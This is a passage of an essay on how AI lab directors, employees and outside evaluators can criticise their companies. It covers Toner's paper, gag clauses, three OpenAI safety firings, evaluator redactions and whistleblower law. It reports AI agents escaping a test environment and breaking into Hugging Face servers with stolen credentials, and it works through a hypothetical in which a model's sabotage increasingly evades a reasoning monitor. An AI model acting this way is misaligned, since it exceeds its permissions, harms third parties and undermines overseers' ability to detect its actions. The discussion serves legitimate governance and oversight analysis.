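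The evidence mostly suggests that the paper did not cause the firing, although the firing followed soon after. The people who spoke to Bajekal said that the episode did not spur the decision. In a 2024 interview reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024), Toner said that the board was "already talking pretty seriously" about firing Altman when he began working against her. At the 2026 trial of OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, she testified that the move to fire Altman started when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns. Robertson and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial, report her saying that a "pattern of behavior" led to the firing, rather than any single act.

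The directors who fired Altman have a reason to deny that they did it over a quarrel about a paper. Sutskever is a more useful witness because he disliked Toner's paper and can't have voted to fire Altman out of sympathy for it. In October 2025, OpenAI's lawyer asked him under oath whether publishing it was appropriate for a board member. He answered that it was "not far from obviously inappropriate", according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. He had discussed Toner's removal with Altman and had at one point supported it. But he also testified that he had been considering removing Altman for at least a year, and had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. Sutskever wrote the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" to executives and setting them against each other.

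The quarrel might still explain the timing. The board had shrunk from nine members to six, and the directors could not agree on replacements. If Toner had left, Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Sutskever would have outnumbered D'Angelo and McCauley by three to two. Altman could then have filled the empty seats with allies if Sutskever voted with him, so anyone who wanted Altman gone had a reason to act while Toner still had a vote. This is an inference from the numbers, and Toner's account doesn't depend on it.

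The claim that the paper gave Altman a pretext rests on the same arithmetic. Days after the firing, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, argued that Altman had seized on "an inoffensive page in a paper no one read" to gain a permanent majority (quoted in Willison, 2023). Altman did stand to benefit from Toner's departure, and the passage was short and obscure. But Sutskever's reaction suggests that someone at OpenAI could sincerely have objected, since he had no wish to strengthen Altman's position. He couldn't recall what Toner had criticised, only that she had praised Anthropic. Altman may well have been angry about the paper and also seen it as an opportunity. If he misled a director about McCauley's views, that would fit either motive.

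A third claim, that Altman's conduct after the paper confirmed several doubts the directors already had, has much better support. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an account by the journalist Keach Hagey, reports that Altman told the board in winter 2022 that a safety committee had approved three additions to GPT-4, and that Toner later learned it had approved only one. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026), she also testified that directors found out about ChatGPT from social media.

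Directors could check what Altman told them about Toner more easily than most of the other complaints. Much of Sutskever's memo rested on screenshots and stories from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and he admitted that he had not spoken to several of the people named in it. He testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". But a director could find out whether McCauley wanted Toner removed just by asking McCauley. *The New Yorker* reported that the directors compared accounts and that some concluded Altman had misrepresented them. Toner called the episode "another example" that damaged their ability to trust him.

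The departing directors had demanded an investigation of the firing as a condition of leaving, and the law firm WilmerHale conducted it. Its findings could have settled much of the dispute, but the firm produced no written report, according to the journalist Ronan Farrow in *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*. In March 2024 OpenAI issued a press release of about 800 words, attributing the firing to a breakdown in trust. Two months later Toner and McCauley argued in *The Economist* that AI companies could not be relied on to govern themselves. Taylor and Summers replied there for the new board, citing the review to reject the idea that safety concerns had made it necessary to replace Altman. Their reply doesn't contradict the former directors' main complaint that they could no longer believe what Altman told them.

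The trial didn't settle whether Altman had lied about McCauley either. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, but the case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose, so the court didn't need to decide that question.

### Loyalty to a company or to a mission

Altman's behaviour towards the board is separate from whether Toner should have published the passage, because he could have been deceitful and still have had a fair complaint about the passage.

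The case for restraint starts from a director's private powers. A director can question the chief executive, ask for documents and vote to replace him, so she has less need to publish than an employee who is ignored by a manager. Toner had used these powers. When Altman said the GPT-4 additions had been approved, she asked for the paperwork, according to Farrow's account in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. Compared with using these powers, publishing a few paragraphs in a policy paper was unlikely to change much at OpenAI.

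Altman was also right that a director's criticism carries weight, and the subject of Toner's paper helps to explain why. An OpenAI director who praises Anthropic's caution puts her seat at risk, so people have more reason to believe her than Anthropic, which risks nothing by praising itself. Readers may also assume that a director is drawing on what she has seen in the boardroom, though Toner wasn't. Her serious private doubts about OpenAI concerned Altman's honesty with the board, and the paper didn't mention them. A regulator could easily have given the passage more weight than it deserved.

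During Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer raised another possible problem by asking about Toner's connections to Anthropic. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker associated with Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's Daniela Amodei. Sutskever also recalled that the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic the weekend after the firing, and that Toner seemed the most supportive. These connections are not a financial stake, and the merger talks came after the paper. Still, a director who publicly prefers a competitor should expect questions about her connections to it.

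However, Toner owed her duty of loyalty to the mission of OpenAI's nonprofit, which was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The nonprofit's board controlled a profit-making business and had a mandate to put the mission ahead of financial interests. Praising Anthropic could have served that mission by encouraging labs to be more careful about releases. Altman reportedly complained of damage to the company, so he also needed to show that this damage harmed the mission.

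Some people at OpenAI thought that anything that weakened the company weakened its mission. One former employee told Bajekal that "The safety mission requires that you win", since a lab that falls behind can't influence how others build AI. But the board existed to judge questions like whether OpenAI's success is good for humanity, and a director can't judge that properly if loyalty requires her to assume the answer.

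After the firing, Toner applied this reasoning to the company's survival. Executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that it would be consistent. She later told *The Wall Street Journal* that she had been responding to a lawyer's warning about the directors' legal duties. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that at the time the answer was "definitely" no.

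A duty to the mission therefore gives a director more freedom to publish, but it also requires her to think about the consequences. Toner's apology is the weakest point in her case, because if she didn't expect anyone outside academia to notice the passage, she can't have weighed its effect on OpenAI very carefully. That is a criticism of how she went about publishing, but it doesn't show that she should have kept quiet.

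She also worked at CSET as an AI policy researcher, and a ban on writing about OpenAI would have stopped her from discussing one of the most important companies in her field while she sat on its board. Under such a ban, a company could silence a critic by offering her a board seat. Some experts would refuse to join on those terms, and OpenAI would lose the independent knowledge that makes outside directors useful. So a nonprofit director should probably be allowed to publish criticism based on public facts, if she has honestly considered whether it serves the mission.

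### Recusal, disclosure and notice

Toner could have left OpenAI out of the paper, but a study of how AI companies signal their intentions would look odd without the maker of ChatGPT. She could instead have recused herself from board decisions on the subjects she wrote about. Recusal would have been the safest course for OpenAI, but it would be a bad rule, because a director who criticised the company's safety record would lose her vote on safety, where an independent director matters most.

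Leaving the passage to Imbrie and Daniels might have helped a little. Toner's name was on the cover, so the paper would have had to state that she took no part in writing the passage. Even then, Altman could have complained that she had lent her name to it, and readers might have suspected that she agreed with it.

Disclosure is easier to defend. A sentence beside the comparison could state that one author sits on OpenAI's board, that the passage uses only public information, and that the board has not endorsed it. This would protect readers more than the company, because it would also draw attention to the critic's position as a director. But it would discourage people from treating the passage as a leak from the board.

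Advance notice comes closest to meeting Altman's complaint. Toner could have sent the draft to every director a week or two before publication and asked them to point out factual mistakes or confidential material, without letting anyone block it. OpenAI could then have prepared a response, and someone would probably have warned her that journalists would notice the line about corner-cutting. The main risk is that a chief executive on the board uses the time to pressure the author. But notice would have made the paper harder to use as a pretext, because directors who had read the draft and raised no objection could hardly call for her removal once it came out.

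## How contracts and confidentiality rules limit criticism

Toner kept criticising OpenAI after she lost her board seat, but many employees who left in those years had agreed not to. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign an agreement with a lifelong non-disparagement clause. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which for some was most of their wealth. The agreement also forbade signatories to mention that it existed, so outsiders could not distinguish a former employee with no complaints from one who had promised not to criticise the company.

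Altman said he was embarrassed by the terms and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Later that month the company dropped the clause from its exit paperwork and released former employees from it, except where the promise bound both sides. By then the clause had probably deterred most of the criticism it was going to, without OpenAI having to sue anyone.

### The clause at Google DeepMind

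A similar dispute broke out at Google DeepMind in London in November 2026. According to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026), which summarises a *Washington Post* investigation, some employees' contracts bar them from criticising Google even after they leave. The *Post* read one contract and interviewed two current employees, who spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation. Many DeepMind employees accepted the clause as a condition of getting the job, whereas people at OpenAI encountered theirs when they were leaving, with money at stake.

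Two DeepMind researchers resigned in October over Google's military work, which prompted colleagues to check their own contracts, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). The dispute grew after Sofia Liguori, a former research engineer, told the BBC why she opposed the military work. A confidentiality duty doesn't prevent that kind of criticism, because it can be made without revealing secrets. DeepMind's 2025 vetting rules don't prevent it either, because they cover papers, whereas the disputed contract clause also covers interviews given years later.

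Google says it does not enforce the restriction against former employees and has changed its terms for new hires, who can therefore leave and criticise it freely. Existing contracts have not changed, so longer-serving employees have to trust executives' assurance that the restriction won't be enforced.

Staff want the words removed, and their worry seems reasonable. Google has described its present practice, and it could change that practice if a former employee says something more damaging than anyone has so far. A court might hold Google to its assurance, but the former employee would have to risk a lawsuit to find out. The assurance, as reported, also covers only people who have left, and Google can discipline current staff without suing them.

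One employee told the *Post* that even "if it's not enforceable", the purpose of the clause is "to basically intimidate people". *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) adds that dozens of employees joined a discussion group about the clause. This is weak evidence of Google's motive, since large companies often leave old wording in contracts out of inertia. But the clause can frighten people whatever Google intended. Google could release everyone from it with a short letter, much as OpenAI did, and would lose nothing by doing so if it will never use the clause.

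### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Confidentiality duties are easier to defend than bans on criticism, but only if employees can tell what those duties forbid. On 1 October 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI did not dismiss them for publishing a critical paper, but their case matters to critics because the three say the rules on sharing information with outside evaluators were unclear. Evaluators can find very little if a lab's staff are afraid to talk to them.

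In July OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and get information they needed for a task. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

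OpenAI first said that the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that on 9 October the company said an investigation had found breaches of "clear policies", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct by all three. The company gave no specifics, and did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

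The day before, Korbak, Wang and Balesni had published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, each gave a quite different account. Korbak's concerned METR. He said separately that OpenAI had told him orally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied, "Talking to METR was my job." According to the letter, the investigation had no precedent, OpenAI was writing its internal policies "in real time", and Korbak made every effort to follow them as they stood.

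Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

Wang's account concerns access to an executive's email, not evaluators. OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and she asked for its removal when she no longer needed it, but the IT department didn't act. The executive's messages were mixed with her own in her inbox. She opened a sensitive one by accident and says she told the executive within minutes.

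All three denied being the source of an article in *The Information* about AI designs that are harder to monitor. They said the article had damaged their work on limiting such designs. They also mentioned a rumour that they had shared a board-level memo, and said OpenAI never raised it with them.

OpenAI's phrase "clear policies" and the researchers' phrase "in real time" could both be accurate. A company can have a clear general rule against sharing sensitive information without approval and still leave its staff unsure who may approve what during an unprecedented investigation. In that case, Korbak could have broken the rule as OpenAI read it while believing he was following it. If Balesni kept his managers informed, that suggests good faith, but they may not have had the authority to approve what he shared. The written policies from August and the messages would settle much of this, but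 neither side has published them. OpenAI may have legitimate reasons for silence, including the employees' privacy and the secrets at issue. The researchers have an obvious interest in presenting their conduct as normal.

Even if OpenAI was right about all three, the kind of verbal explanation Korbak describes gives his former colleagues no clear rule to follow. A researcher who still works with METR can't tell whether Korbak sent a forbidden document, used the wrong channel or was too frank, so the cautious response is to tell METR less. The letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would protect both the company's secrets and its staff.

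### What employees can say in public

OpenAI tolerates some public dissent. According to the letter, 394 of its employees signed the Pacing the Frontier petition, named after a term Wang had coined. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, counts more than 1,000 signatories across OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. She also reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, cancelled a further $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group after some researchers openly criticised it. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly attacked its safety practices, several colleagues endorsed his concerns and stayed in their jobs.

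Curi says companies let the best researchers comment widely on social media, criticise competitors and argue about strategy partly because these researchers are so hard to replace. That is less reassuring for a junior employee, or for one who specialises in finding faults rather than building better models.

The petition is good evidence that OpenAI employees can take a public position on policy, particularly in large numbers. It is weaker evidence that they can publish critical research. Signing a petition discloses nothing confidential, and a company can't easily dismiss 394 people at once. But a paper with internal measurements of a product's failures may contain confidential information, and it has only a few named authors.

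### What outside evaluators may publish

Outside evaluators should be freer than employees to publish criticism, since they work for somebody else. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised this freedom to embedded evaluators, who work inside a lab with much of the access its own staff have. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that these evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence".

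The private negotiations were apparently harder. Both labs had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The labs feared that embedded evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. Measures under discussion included having lab employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. Both measures would limit the spread of secrets without giving the lab any say over what evaluators publish, though people may be less candid with an evaluator when a colleague is watching.

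Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators published until at least 5 October, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Anthropic replied that this description didn't fit all its work. It said that evaluators it already knew chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

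Both replies describe editorial control, although OpenAI's is narrower. Anthropic's reason for treating new firms differently is understandable, because an inexperienced evaluator may misread a result or fail to recognise a secret. But a lab could correct mistakes by commenting on a draft, and requiring its approval also lets it block an accurate report. New firms also have the most to lose by arguing, since they have no record with other labs and the lab chooses its own evaluators.

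According to Stan, Reuters also saw one contract that let evaluators publish even confidential details without the labs' consent. That is more than most critics would ask for, but it suggests that a lab can work with evaluators without a veto over what they publish.

Amodei's promise was about key findings, so a lab could honour it and still remove details, but sometimes a detail is itself the finding. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what labs regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. For example, a new design that makes a model cheaper to run might also stop it from writing out its reasoning, which people could otherwise check for signs of misbehaviour. The design would be a trade secret worth a great deal to competitors as well as the reason the model is harder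 to supervise.

### A redaction that keeps the finding

Suppose an evaluator gives two versions of an unreleased model 100 opportunities each for sabotage, and both versions take all of them. A monitoring program reads the model's written reasoning to detect the sabotage. The evaluator's draft states: "During training, the lab gave the model extra reward for reasoning in fewer than 200 words. The monitor caught 90 of 100 acts of sabotage before this training and 60 afterwards."

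The lab objects that its reward scheme is a trade secret. The evaluator changes the first sentence to "The lab changed how it trained the model's reasoning", adds that it has withheld the details at the lab's request, and leaves the second sentence unchanged. Like the CIA's rule for its former officers, this edit removes only secret information. Competitors can't copy the scheme from the text, but readers still learn that undetected sabotage rose from 10 cases in 100 to 40 after a change in training.

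A much smaller cut could do more harm. If the lab removed the words "90 of 100 acts of sabotage before this training and", the report would state only that the monitor caught 60 afterwards. Readers would see one mediocre score and no sign that supervision had worsened. OpenAI's offer to let evaluators disclose large cuts wouldn't cover a cut this small. Evaluators would do better to disclose every cut and state whether it affected a conclusion.

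Even the good redaction withholds useful information. Another lab that rewards short reasoning won't learn that it may have the same problem, and outside researchers can't check whether the reward scheme caused the decline. An independent reviewer could read the full version and confirm that the public one is fair. A regulator could also receive the details in confidence, so that outside scrutiny would not depend entirely on the public version.

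### What the law protects

An insider who can't publish may still be able to make a protected disclosure. This is a report of wrongdoing or danger for which the law forbids retaliation, if the person makes it in the way the law requires. The law usually specifies who may receive the report, and journals and conferences are rarely included.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers of the most powerful AI models. Its strongest protection is for "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Under section 1107.1 of the state's Labor Code, as FindLaw reproduces it, a developer may not punish such an employee for reporting a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract, including a confidentiality agreement, to prevent the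 report. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but doesn't have to be right. The same protection covers reports that the developer has broken SB 53's transparency rules.

The employee must report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

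"Catastrophic risk" means only a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control. The researcher who found that a chatbot gave wrong drug doses in Spanish could not use this provision, however many patients the errors harmed, because wrong medical advice is not on the list.

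An employee might be able to use section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law to a government agency or a suitable person at work. SB 53 forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, so section 1102.5 can protect an employee who reasonably believes the company's safety report is misleading and tells the attorney general. The employee may not be protected if they publish a correction themselves, because SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when danger is imminent, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out.

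LawAI notes that neither SB 53 nor the Labor Code covers contractors or board members, and that evaluation providers get no protection from retaliation. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that early drafts of SB 53 did cover contractors. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, which is trivial for one with more than $500 million in revenue, though an employee can also sue for damages.

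California may soon do more for evaluators. Governor Newsom has signed AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and standards for their independence. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, November 2026) announced proposals for mandatory independent testing. Rules on independence could limit a lab's control over a report, depending on how the state writes them.

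The United Kingdom's Employment Rights Act 1996 is broader. It protects workers, including many agency staff, who disclose information they reasonably believe shows a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a danger to anyone's health or safety, environmental damage or a cover-up of any of these. They must also reasonably believe the disclosure is in the public interest. A risk to a single patient can be enough, so the finding about drug doses would probably qualify.

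The easiest route is to tell the employer. A worker can also go to a regulator on an official list if the matter falls within its remit and the worker reasonably believes the information is substantially true. Public disclosure is possible too, but the conditions are stricter. The worker must not act for personal gain, and going public must be reasonable in the circumstances. Normally the worker must also have raised the matter already, or have good reason to expect retaliation or the destruction of evidence. The Act relaxes some of these conditions for exceptionally serious failures. A researcher in London who reported the dosing errors internally and got no response might therefore be able to publish them with legal protection, while her colleague in California would have no explicit right to do so. But a tribunal would decide whether the London researcher had acted reasonably only after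 she had taken the risk of publishing, and it would consider whom she told and how serious the danger was.

The Act also voids any contract term to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. DeepMind's clause therefore can't lawfully stop a former employee from reporting a danger to health through the proper route. But much criticism discloses no crime, danger or cover-up, and in those cases the Act doesn't override the clause. For example, a former engineer might argue that a lawful military contract is immoral, or that Google should build smaller models.
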